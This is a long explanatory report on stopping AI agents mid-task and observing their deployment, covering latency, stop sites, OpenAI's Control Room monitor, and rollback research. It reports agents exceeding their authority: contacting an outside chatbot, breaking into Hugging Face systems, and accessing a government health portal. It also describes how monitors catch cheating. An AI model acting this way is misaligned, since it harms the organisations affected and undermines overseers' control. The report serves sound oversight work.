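# Interrupting AI agents mid-action, and observing how they are deployed

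## Agents, actions, and what it means to stop or see them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools that change things outside it. It might file expense claims, repair software or pay a company's bills. Someone may want to stop it partway because the instructions were wrong or circumstances have changed. Interruptibility means that authorised people can pause, redirect or stop an agent at any point. The operator of a website the agent visits, or a firm that competes with its owner, may also want to know that it is running and on whose behalf. Observability is the degree to which a given outsider can learn and verify such facts.

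An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 produced a broader definition of interruptibility. It requires that "human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse an AI agent's actions" whenever they choose, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. Pausing, redirecting and stopping change what the agent does next, while reversing undoes what it has already done. Reversal often depends on a bank or a mail server that the agent's owner does not control, so an owner may be able to stop an agent without being able to undo any of its actions.

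The question became practical in 2026 because agents had begun to work for hours and had real credentials. METR (2026), which measures AI systems by how long their tasks take people, found that this length had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reported that, at the start of the year, the best measured model succeeded around half the time on software tasks that take people about five hours. By December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, ordinary subscribers worldwide could have an agent fill in their saved logins and complete purchases with their approval.

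### How an agent acts

The model is the trained network that produces text, including requests to use tools. The harness is the ordinary software that runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions the model requests. Tools are the services the harness uses to carry out those actions, such as an email account, a payment system or a command line. A tool call is a single request from the model for an action, such as sending a payment or editing a file.

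A model only produces text, so it can't change anything outside itself without a harness. If it writes a request for a payment, no money moves until the harness passes the request to the bank. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) describes how the harness and model work in a cycle. The harness first assembles the instructions and history for the model, shortening the history if it is too long. The model returns text, which the harness sorts into plain prose and tool calls. The harness checks each tool call against its permission rules, executes those that pass, adds the results to the history and keeps a record of the run. The model then reads the results, and the cycle repeats.

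Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent for help with the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each receipt photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim through the company's system. The system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent has no information about the limit, so it pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, and continues once the user agrees. If the user refuses and stops the run, any claims the agent has already submitted remain in the company's system.

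The word "harness" has more than one meaning. Anthropic uses it for the instructions and guardrails around the model and counts the tools and the environment separately. Liu uses it for the whole layer of software between the model's output and external action. This wider sense suits questions about stopping, because a stop order has to act on whatever executes the tool calls. The relevant parts of this layer are the operator's controls, the permission checks, the limit on the number of cycles, and the saved state from which a run can resume. Every harness in Liu's review caps the number of cycles, so a run will end even if nobody is watching it.

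Agents can also start other agents. Anthropic describes coding products in which an agent hands parts of a task to sub-agents that work in parallel, and concedes that users then no longer see the work as a single thread. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine a coordinating agent that produces a financial report by delegating the search for company filings, the extraction of figures and the analysis of trends to three different agents. If the user stops the coordinator during the search, the order may not reach the searching agent, which may be running as a separate process or on another company's computers.

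Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore want reliable tracking of every process that an agent starts or delegates. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, had already argued that the original user should be able to end all the sub-agents gracefully. Both papers recommend what designers should build, but neither tests a system that does it.

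### Kinds of stopping

In ordinary speech, "stop" covers several operations, which differ in what they do to the agent and its earlier work.

| Operation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent and keeps its place, so that it can continue | A user suspends a hotel booking to check the dates, then lets it go on |
| Halt | Ends further action by the agent, whatever happens to its earlier effects | A user stops an agent that has sent two of five meeting invitations, and those two stand |
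| Recall | Halts an agent already sent out and withdraws those of its effects that are not yet final | A shop stops its ordering agent and cancels the orders that have not yet shipped |
| Rollback | Restores exactly the state that existed before an action | A programmer returns a set of files to the version saved before the agent edited them |
| Permanent shutdown | Ends the agent's deployment for good | A company retires its billing agent, revokes its passwords and deletes its scheduled runs |

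The meeting example comes from Shavit and colleagues, and it shows that stopping an agent may resolve little. Two people now expect a meeting that nobody is arranging. Rollback is impossible once they have read the invitation, but the organiser can tell them that the meeting may not take place. Such a message is compensation, a further action that makes up for an effect that no one can exactly undo. Shavit and colleagues suggest preparing it in advance, as a small script that automatically notifies the two guests if the agent stops.

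Other actions can be withdrawn until the point of no return, after which no one can withdraw their effects. For the shop's order, that point might come when the parcel leaves the warehouse. A single run usually includes some actions that are easy to reverse and some that are impossible to reverse, so the result of a recall depends heavily on when it arrives.

An operator can stop some of an agent's actions without shutting the agent down. Shavit and colleagues distinguish ending an agent's operation from halting one category of its actions, for example by revoking its access to financial credentials. An agent that can no longer use the company's card can still finish sorting invoices. Tomašev and colleagues likewise ask for standard ways to stop either a single action or the entire run.

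Pausing an agent, unlike halting it, requires the harness to save enough information for the work to continue correctly. Liu warns that if an interruption falls in the middle of a step and the harness retries that step, the repetition can silently corrupt data. For example, a harness that has no record of whether a payment went through may send it again. Liu's remedy is to build tools so that repeating a call produces no duplicate effect. Tomašev and colleagues treat safe resumption as part of interruptibility, because some interruptions will turn out to have been unwarranted.

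A halt is safe if it leaves the agent in a safe state, meaning that the halted system does no further harm and can be left as it is. An agent that only reads documents is in a safe state at almost any moment, but one that has moved half of a firm's customer records to a new database is not if staff are already working from both copies. Shavit and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a malfunctioning agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency and shutting it down could do more harm than letting it continue.

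### Deployment posture

Usually only an agent's user and the company that operates it can stop it. Everyone else has to rely on what they can find out about it. An agent's deployment posture is the set of facts about its deployment that matter to others: whether it is running, for whom, with what authority, in what mode, and whether it can be recalled.

An outsider may not even know that an agent is running. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. On several business platforms, a new email or a change in a database can start an agent, with no person involved while it works. A customer who gets a reply at 3 a.m. cannot tell from the time whether a person or an agent sent it.

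An agent can belong to more than one party, since one company may have built it, another may operate it, and the operator's customer may have assigned its task. Shavit and colleagues propose giving each running agent a unique identifier, with information about its user, that a third party could demand before a high-stakes transaction. Tomašev and colleagues propose a cryptographic identifier tied to the verified legal identity of the owner.

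Permissions determine what an agent may do. Anthropic's products let a user choose, for each kind of action, whether to always allow it, require approval or block it. For example, a user can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval for every invitation it sends. Someone who receives an invitation cannot see these settings, so they cannot tell whether a person approved it.

An agent's mode is what it is currently doing with its authority. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a Plan Mode in which it presents its intended steps and waits for the user to edit or approve them. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, are always on and have their own cloud computer. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes background research in which they only read and do not take action. Two agents with the same permissions can therefore pose very different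 risks at a given moment, and an agent can switch from reading to acting faster than an outsider can notice.

Of the facts about an agent, whether it can be recalled changes most over time. The owner must have a working stop button, and the agent's effects must still be reversible, so an agent that can be recalled when an outsider asks may no longer be recallable a minute later.

Standards work has begun to address some of these facts. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to *Agents of Chaos*, a study of how agents fail in real environments, the initiative's priority areas are agent identity, authorization and security. Identity and authorization correspond closely to whose the agent is and what it may do. Mode and recall are not among the named priorities.

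### Stopping without seeing, and seeing without stopping

Interruptibility concerns the power that authorised people have over an agent, and observability concerns what outsiders know about it. An agent can be interruptible, observable, both or neither.

A shop might run a restocking agent with a verified identifier, a published spending limit and a working stop button. The identifier and limit let suppliers see what they are dealing with, and the button lets the shop end the run at any time. In 2025, ChatGPT Agent offered part of this visibility by cryptographically signing its web requests, so that websites could verify where the requests came from. Staufer and colleagues found that none of the other 29 agents they studied did this.

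If the shop keeps the stop button but drops the identifier, its agent looks like any customer with a browser when it visits suppliers' websites. The suppliers don't know that it is an agent or that someone can stop it. Six of the 30 agents used browser labels resembling Chrome's and connected from residential or local IP addresses, which makes their traffic look like a person's.

In the reverse case, everyone can see the agent but nobody can stop it. An example is a bidding agent whose owner publishes its name, budget and bidding rule, proves them to the other bidders, and then locks the program until the auction closes. Browser Use, a web-browsing agent in the index, came close to being neither visible nor stoppable. Users had no way to get involved once a task had begun, and it was marketed as browsing "like a human."

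The totals in the index show that real products can also have one of these properties without the other. Of the 30 agents, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. At least 11 agents (20 + 21 − 30) must therefore have had a documented way for users to stop them but no published assurance that outsiders would be told they were dealing with an AI. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with developers and ran no tests, so some of the documented stops may work badly and some agents may have stops that are undocumented.

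The locked bidding program also shows that an owner might deliberately give up the power to stop an agent. Locking the program is a commitment, a step that makes it harder or impossible to choose otherwise later. It can discourage rival bidders only if they know about it and believe it. In a military confrontation, the same choice affects crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, because an opponent's reasons to wait or attack depend on whether a force can be called back.

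### A run of forty payments

In a simple example, a company's agent has to pay 40 suppliers from a list of account numbers that a faulty file transfer has corrupted. The agent sends one payment every 5 seconds, starting at second 5, so payment number *n* leaves at second 5*n* and the fortieth at second 200.

The bank lets the company withdraw a payment until 60 seconds after the agent sends it. Payment *n* therefore reaches its point of no return at second 5*n* + 60, which is second 65 for the first payment and second 260 for the last. Halting the agent prevents the payments it has not yet sent. Recalling it also withdraws the sent payments that the bank can still return. How many payments fall into each group depends on when someone gives the order and on the stop latency, which is the time from the order until the agent can take no further action.

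## Where a stop order takes effect and how long it takes

Stopping an agent involves four steps. Someone notices a problem, decides to intervene and sends an order, and the order then takes effect. Stop latency is only the time between sending the order and its taking effect, but the agent also keeps working during the earlier steps.

Suppose the bank rejects one of the corrupted account numbers in the run of forty payments, and its error message arrives at second 60, when 12 payments have left. An accountant reads the message, checks the supplier list and orders a stop at second 100, by which time 8 more have left. If the order takes 35 seconds to take effect, payments 21 to 27 leave between second 105 and second 135, the last one at the moment of the stop. The stop prevents the other 13 payments, and the company may still be able to withdraw some of the 27 already sent.

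If an agent works at a steady pace, the number of actions it takes during a delay is the length of the delay divided by the time between actions. At one payment every 5 seconds, the agent makes 35 / 5 = 7 payments during the 35 seconds of stop latency and 8 during the accountant's 40 seconds. An instant decision would therefore prevent one more payment than an instant stop. The company could also slow the agent down. At one payment a minute, the agent would make at most one payment during a latency of 35 seconds, compared with 3,500 at 100 payments a second.

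### Six places to stop an agent

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six parts of an agent system where a stop order can act: the model, the tool interfaces, the agent server, the model server, the hardware and the power supply. The agent server is the computer that runs the harness. The model server runs the model and returns its text, and it often belongs to another company. For the agent that pays suppliers, a stop at each of the six would work roughly as follows.

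| Site | What the stop does | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A message tells the model to request no more payments | Tool calls that the harness has already received, or everything if the model does not comply |
| Tool interfaces | The bank cancels the agent's access key and accepts no new payments from it | The model and the harness, which can still use email and other tools |
| Agent server | The company shuts down the harness, so nothing there executes the model's requests | Sub-agents on other computers, and payments already scheduled at the bank |
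| Model server | The provider rejects the agent's requests, so the model produces no more text for it | Any program that the agent has already started |
| Hardware | The chips that run the model stop working | The harness and its programs, and the model itself if another data centre also runs it |
| Power | Every machine on that supply goes off | Anything on another supply, including the bank's computers |

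Of the six stops, only the one addressed to the model depends on the model complying. Perez points out that the software that turns the model's text into action is conventional. Revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop that software whatever the model writes.

Whether to cut off the agent server or the model server depends on how the agent does its work. If the model requests each payment separately, cutting off the model server ends the run after the payment in progress. But the model might have written a short program that goes through all forty rows of the list. Once the harness has started that program, it runs without the model, so cutting off the model server prevents no payments. Shutting down the agent server ends the program partway through the list.

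The sites also differ in how much else a stop interrupts. Cancelling the bank key affects only payments, but these include staff wages if the payroll software uses the same key. A stop at the model server can affect far more people. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access returned only on July 1.

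Stopping an agent through hardware is coarser still. Perez cites James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes building many small security circuits into each AI chip so that it works only while it holds a valid, cryptographically signed licence. The issuer could then stop the chip by withholding the next licence, so the stop latency would be the time left on the current one. If each licence covered a day's work, an agent could run for up to a day after the decision to stop it. The stop would also end every other job on the chip. Hardware is therefore a poor way to stop a faulty payment run, but it could still work if someone had taken over all the software above it.

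An organisation can apply a stop order at more than one site. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued guidance in August 2026 that covers cutting an agent's access to both the network and the model. Cutting off the model prevents the agent from planning new steps, but a program it has already started could still reach the bank unless network access is cut too.

### Sub-agents and queued jobs

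Even a well-chosen stop can leave parts of the work running. Suppose the payment agent has started a sub-agent on another computer to email each supplier that payment is coming. When the company shuts down the payment agent, the sub-agent becomes an orphan, a process that keeps running after the process that started it has ended. The sub-agent then emails suppliers 28 to 40 about payments that will never arrive.

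The harness can stop the orphaned sub-agent by keeping the record of processes that Tomašev and colleagues recommend and sending the stop order down the whole chain. Another method is to run every sub-agent on the original agent's permissions, so that revoking those permissions once affects all the sub-agents. Neither method reaches a sub-agent that another company runs under its own passwords, unless that company also acts on the order.

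Queued jobs are harder to find because nothing is running yet. If the agent has scheduled 20 payments for the next morning, they sit on the bank's computers, and none of the stops in the table cancels them. Someone has to cancel them at the bank. Triggers also remain after a stop. If a new email starts an agent, halting today's run doesn't prevent the next email from starting another. Perez compares stopping an agent to shutting down a chemical plant, where operators must close things down in a set order. A halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and a clean stop has to deal with each of them.

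A message that a job has stopped can also be wrong. Jha (2025), a developer writing on a Microsoft support forum, described sending a long request to GPT-4.1 as a background job and cancelling it within a second. The service listed the job as cancelled, but a few minutes later listed it as completed, with the full response available. This single report doesn't show how common the problem is. The harm was small because the job only produced text. If a payment service behaved the same way, a company might stop looking for a run that was still sending money. A safer check is to look for new effects, for example by watching the bank account for several minutes after the stop.

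### When the stop mechanism fails

The controls that stop an agent are software and can fail. A control fails closed if its failure stops the agent, and fails open if its failure leaves the agent running.

Industrial plants commonly use the first arrangement. In their automatic shutdown systems, sensors trigger valves when a measurement such as pressure crosses a limit. Perez describes a common configuration in which a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state, so a cut cable has the same effect as a shutdown order.

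Failing closed also offers some protection against sabotage. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the safety controllers. According to Perez, they discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. If a control fails open, an attacker who disables it can leave the process running with no protection, and the operators may not notice.

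A company can apply the same principle to an agent's permissions. For example, the bank key might expire after a minute unless the company renews it. If the company's network went down, the payments would stop within a minute without anyone sending a stop order. An orphaned sub-agent using that key would lose access at the same time.

The drawback is that an outage in the control then stops every agent that depends on it, including those working properly. If the agents pay suppliers, some payments will be late. Stopping an agent that is helping in a medical emergency would be much worse. A designer might let that agent continue when the main control fails and give staff a separate way to stop it. The right choice depends on whether the agent is near a safe state most of the time.

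Machinery standards distinguish an immediate stop, which cuts power at once, from a controlled stop, which cuts power only after the machine has stopped. An immediate stop might interrupt an agent after it sends a payment but before the harness records it, so the agent could send the payment again on restart. A controlled stop would let the harness finish the record first. This adds a few seconds to the stop latency, which is usually acceptable for an agent that sends one payment every 5 seconds. A controlled stop is a poor choice if the harness is malfunctioning, because it relies on the harness to carry out the last steps correctly.

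### OpenAI's Control Room

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI announced a system that uses several of these ideas. *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks the jobs on the company's research computers and can stop any of them. The jobs include training runs, evaluations and data processing, and many involve agents.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room controls a job's access to models. When a researcher starts a job, its code requests a unique identifier from Control Room. A job that involves agents must also have an approved safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine produces the output only if Control Room confirms that the job still has permission.

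To stop the job, a researcher or monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the job's identifier. Control Room records the job as terminated. The engine then denies the job's next request for output and every request after that.

On Perez's list, the stop acts at the model server. OpenAI chose this point because its research jobs run on many different pieces of code, which researchers change often. A safety check inside each job would be easy to break or leave out. The inference layer has far fewer paths, which all work in much the same way, so a single check there can cover every job.

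The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores recent permission answers in a cache and reuses them for a short time. Research jobs request output so often that checking with the central service every time would overload it. A job that requests output ten times a second would need 350 checks in 35 seconds without a cache, and perhaps only one with it. But a job that received permission just before the stop order can continue until that answer expires. A shorter expiry time would make stops faster but require more checks. OpenAI says it is working to bring the delay down to zero.

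Control Room fails closed, meaning that if the service becomes unavailable, the engines deny all requests until it returns. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the same happens if someone switches the service off or tampers with it. The protection covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. An outage would therefore halt much of the company's research but leave customers' agents running, because OpenAI serves its products from separate infrastructure with its own procedures for taking a model offline.

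CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that a terminated job's process may keep running after it loses its permission, but it can get no more output from the models. This almost completely halts an agent that needs the model at every step. Sub-agents that use the same identifier also lose the model. However, a program that an agent has already started can keep running, like the one that works through the supplier list by itself. OpenAI would need to shut down the machine or cut its network connection to stop that too.

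The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI, and CIOL notes that the company has published no results on how the system performs under different conditions. OpenAI also hasn't said how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops were false alarms. Its descriptions measure the time from different points. *Control Room* counts from the decision to intervene, but a statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* counts from when the service receives the instruction. If an engineer needed ten minutes to find the right job identifier, the second measure would exclude that time.

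### Delays before the order

An incident seven weeks before the announcement shows how long the earlier steps can take. On September 20, 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot without authorisation. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, the monitoring system detected this about 15 minutes later, and a human reviewer began looking at it 3 minutes after that. But the run continued until someone stopped it manually, about two and a half hours later.

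OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. When it didn't, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped," the company said, according to NDTV. The reviewer had acknowledged the alert, so the delay came after detection. The failed automatic stop may also have slowed the human decision, because staff who expect a machine to halt anything serious might take a continuing run as a sign that nothing serious has happened.

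Two and a half hours is 9,000 seconds, more than 250 times Control Room's maximum latency of 35 seconds. An agent acting every five seconds, as the payment agent does, would take 1,800 actions in that time, compared with 7 during a 35-second stop. It would take 180 during detection alone. Control Room could have ended the September run within 35 seconds of a stop order, but it could not have determined whether to send one.

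OpenAI had already set deadlines for these steps in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so the human process fails closed. An agent can still run for an hour after a concern surfaces before anyone misses a deadline. At one action every 5 seconds, that is 720 actions, and a stop that takes 35 seconds would add about 1% more.

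Faster detection is possible but takes more computing power. OpenAI's monitoring uses classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. According to Help Net Security, this adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. Some models are also easier to monitor than others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out.

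A monitor might raise the alarm before any harm occurs. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor detected 94.7% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. Whether this is early enough depends on the stop latency and the length of each step. If each step took 5 seconds, the average warning would come 18.5 seconds before the violation, and a stop that took 35 seconds would take effect too late even if the monitor sent the order instantly. If each step took a minute, the same stop would take effect with more than three minutes to spare.

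Other problems go unnoticed for weeks. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. A stop button would have made no difference by the time OpenAI discovered this, which Mediafax reports was 54 days later, on August 11, during a review of its models' past activity.

People can also notice the harm without knowing which agent is responsible. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own side but did not know where it came from. Perez notes that OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents. OpenAI could have shut the agents down, but during those days it did not know that they were the cause.

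Software vendors now sell kill switches to companies that use agents, which shows that there is demand for a quick way to stop one. The main objection is that a kill switch is little help to a customer who doesn't know which agent to stop. That customer can instead stop a whole category of agents. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused its frontier models for every research job that could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It then assessed the jobs one by one before letting them resume. A company that keeps a register of its agents, with an owner and an identifier for each, can avoid some of this disruption.

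Practice may help people decide faster to stop an agent. In a stand-down drill, an organisation orders working agents to stop and checks how long they take and what is left running. This could reveal, before an emergency, that an automatic stop does not work or that two teams each expect the other to act. Two escalator accidents provide some evidence that preparation helps. In February 2026 a man became trapped in an escalator at a Boston-area station, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The accidents can't prove that the campaign caused the faster response, but the button worked equally fast both times, so the difference was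 in how long people took to press it.

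## What can be undone after an agent is halted partway

When the payment agent stops at second 135, it has sent 27 payments, and stopping it does not reverse any of them. Each payment becomes final 60 seconds after it is sent, so payments 1 to 15 are final, but the company can still withdraw payments 16 to 27.

| Moment of the halt | Sent | Final | Can still be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second 60, when the bank's error message arrives | 12 | 0 | 12 |
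| Second 100, when the accountant orders the stop | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Second 135, when the stop takes effect | 27 | 15 | 12 |

The last column stays at 12 because a 60-second window holds 12 payments sent 5 seconds apart. From second 65 on, every 5 seconds of delay makes one more payment final. An instant halt at second 100 would have left 8 final payments instead of 15, and an immediate recall at second 60 could have recovered all the money.

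The company also has to withdraw the 12 payments in time. Payment 16 becomes final 5 seconds after the halt, and payment 27 after 195 seconds. A single order to the bank might recover all 12. An accountant who needs 25 seconds to cancel each payment by hand could recover two at most.

How the company stops the agent affects what it can recover. If the company cancels the agent's bank key and has no other access to the account, it can't withdraw any payments. A second key that only permits withdrawing payments would avoid this. The company has to ask the recipients of the 15 final payments to send the money back, but it may not know who they are because the account numbers were corrupted.

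### Halting between two dependent steps

A halt can leave things worse than if the agent had finished or never started. An agent moving a traveller to a different hotel might cancel the old booking before making the new one. If someone halts it between the two steps, the traveller has no room. If the agent books the new room first, the same halt leaves her with two rooms, which costs money but is easier to fix. Designers can often choose an order of steps that makes an interruption less harmful, but some tasks have no safe order.

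A halt during a single step can lead to the duplicate payments that Liu warns about, because the confirmation may never reach the harness. Engineers call this a lost acknowledgement. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents recover from one. They ran two small open-weight models on 12 business workflows, pairing each run that had a fault with an otherwise identical fault-free run. The agents completed 83.5% of the fault-free runs. In the pairs where they completed the fault-free run, they recovered correctly from the lost acknowledgement only 46.7% of the time. When the harness simply repeated the failed call, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge.

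The usual way to prevent duplicates is to attach a unique key to each request so that the service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. This worked every time in the three workflows whose services supported it. Most of the other services ignored the keys, so duplicates across all the workflows fell only to 45.4%. An agent's owner therefore can't solve the problem without support from the services.

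Sah and colleagues injected faults rather than stop orders, but a stop that cuts the connection at the same moment creates the same uncertainty. The main models they tested were much weaker than current ones, although newer commercial models showed a similar gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault. All three recovery methods they tried broke down in a further test, where the fault struck partway through a change with several parts.

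### Classes of action

How much of a halted run is recoverable depends on the kinds of action the agent took. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes:

- An idempotent action leaves the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file. (In computing the word usually has a wider meaning, covering any action that has no further effect when repeated.)
- A reversible action has an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file and can delete it again.
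- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable result. An agent might cancel a ticket for a fee.
- An irreversible action has no compensation, or none at a reasonable cost. A settled payment is an example.

From these classes they define the reversibility ratio of a task, written ρ:

ρ = (number of idempotent and reversible tools) / (number of all tools available for the task)

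If the payment agent can read the supplier list, save drafts, email suppliers and send payments, its ratio ρ is 2/4 = 0.5. The owner can easily calculate this before the run begins, as a warning of how hard the agent's work will be to undo. However, the ratio doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. The payment agent reads the list once and pays up to forty times, so almost all of its steps are hard to undo. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of *n* steps will contain at least (1 − ρ)*n* compensable or irreversible actions on average, but an agent that mostly reads would take fewer.

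A fixed class also leaves out time. The same payment is easy to withdraw after 30 seconds and final after 60.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes, R0 to R4. The extra class, R3, covers actions that only a person or an outside process can reverse. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | R0, no effect | Reading the supplier list |
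| Reversible | R1, restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | R2, compensable | Booking a ticket with a known cancellation fee |
| No separate class | R3, hard to recover | Changing who has access to an account |
| Irreversible | R4, irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a file |

The schemes differ on email. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat any message meant for outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it, because recipients may have already read it. Which view fits depends on the harm. A correction repairs most of the damage from an email that gives the wrong meeting time, but it doesn't help a patient whose medical records the agent sent to a stranger.

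### How far back to go

People often interrupt an agent to change its instructions and then let it continue. The agent has to decide how much of its work to undo. Zhai and colleagues describe the cost of adapting as a sum:

AdaptCost = C_comp + C_waste

C_comp is the cost of the compensating actions, and C_waste is the cost of the completed steps the agent discards. The proposed method for keeping their sum low is earliest-conflict rollback. The agent searches its past steps for the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. If that action is step *i*, the agent returns to the point after step *i* − 1, undoes or compensates for the later steps, and makes a new plan from there. If the conflicting action is irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions from any rollback point.

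In one test run, an agent was organising an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead. The agent had taken eight steps that it could keep and had then issued a proposal for the dinner. It took a further action to counteract the proposal and planned the barbecue from there. A second agent that started over ran out of steps before it finished.

The proof that this rule is optimal assumes that a partial run fits the new instructions exactly when every compensable and irreversible action in it still fits, and that rolling back further never reduces the effort of compensation or the amount of wasted work. Under these assumptions, a rollback that stops before reaching the conflict leaves it in place, while one that goes back further than necessary has no benefit and may add effort or waste.

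Each assumption about compatibility and compensation can fail in ordinary work. If the user sets a new limit on total spending, each booking may fit within the limit while all of them together exceed it. A travel company might refund a whole package but charge a fee to cancel only the hotel, so undoing more would cost less. The proof also compares only rollback points and does not cover selective repairs. If payment 20 were the only wrong one in the payment run, the rule would withdraw payments 20 to 27, although withdrawing payment 20 alone would be enough.

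Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, a set of simulated tasks in event planning, travel and report publishing. Each task took 12 to 15 steps, and the instructions changed partway through. The main experiment had 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, across several ways of responding to the change. A separate model graded the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new instructions | Quality | Completed steps thrown away |
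|---|---|---|
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Compensate for everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the new instructions | 1.99 | 0 |

A full restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps as rollback, and the difference in quality was not statistically significant. However, rollback runs used about 17% more tokens than restarts, so they did not save computation. Rollback's advantage over simply continuing was modest and almost disappeared with the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

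The test made rollback easier because each new instruction contradicted the first compensable action the agent had taken, which in the dinner example was also the most recent. If the user had noticed ten steps later, the agent would have had more to undo. The tools were also simulated, so every compensation was available when the agent asked for it, whereas a real caterer might refuse to cancel.

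### When undoing erases other people's work

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring a previous state exactly. Someone must have recorded the full state, the agent or its owner must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A log of past actions may meet only the first condition.

They applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They labelled 333 of the tools R0 because these change nothing. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 49 restorable or compensable. An agent with all 536 tools would have a reversibility ratio of about 0.68, even though more than half of the tools that change anything would be irreversible.

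These labels are drafts and depend on judgement. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher (harder to undo) and 6 were lower. The registry listed 31 of the sampled tools as restorable, but Sufi put only two tools in that class. The 51% match is not an accuracy rate, because Sufi was the only reviewer, was also a co-author, and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change or who could reverse it, so two companies could label the same tool differently without either making a factual error.

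Even a successful restoration can do damage if other people have kept working. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, and a later edit changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

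Two other cases were similar:

- In Git, a system that records versions of software, an agent saved a change and then another contributor saved one. The command to go back one version removed the contributor's change from the current version and kept the agent's.
- An agent created a database table, and a new row was later added to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state and destroyed the row.

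A simple guard prevented the damage in both cases by checking for later changes and refusing to undo if it found any. The cases show that matching the original state is a poor test of success, but not how often recoveries go wrong, because Waghmare and Sufi chose them to expose weaknesses. The chance of a conflict also grows with time, since colleagues build on an agent's work without knowing that someone may later want to remove it.

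### Moving the point of no return

Designers can make more of an agent's work recoverable by saving earlier states, preparing compensation, or delaying outside effects until someone has checked them.

A checkpoint is a saved state to which a run can return, and it has to cover both the agent's history and its environment. If the harness restored the payment agent's history from second 50 but left the bank account as it was, the agent would find ten payments in its record and send the eleventh again. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the two together and keeps a memory of the abandoned attempt, so that the agent can avoid repeating a mistake. This works for files and programs that the system controls, but it can't bring back money that has left the bank account.

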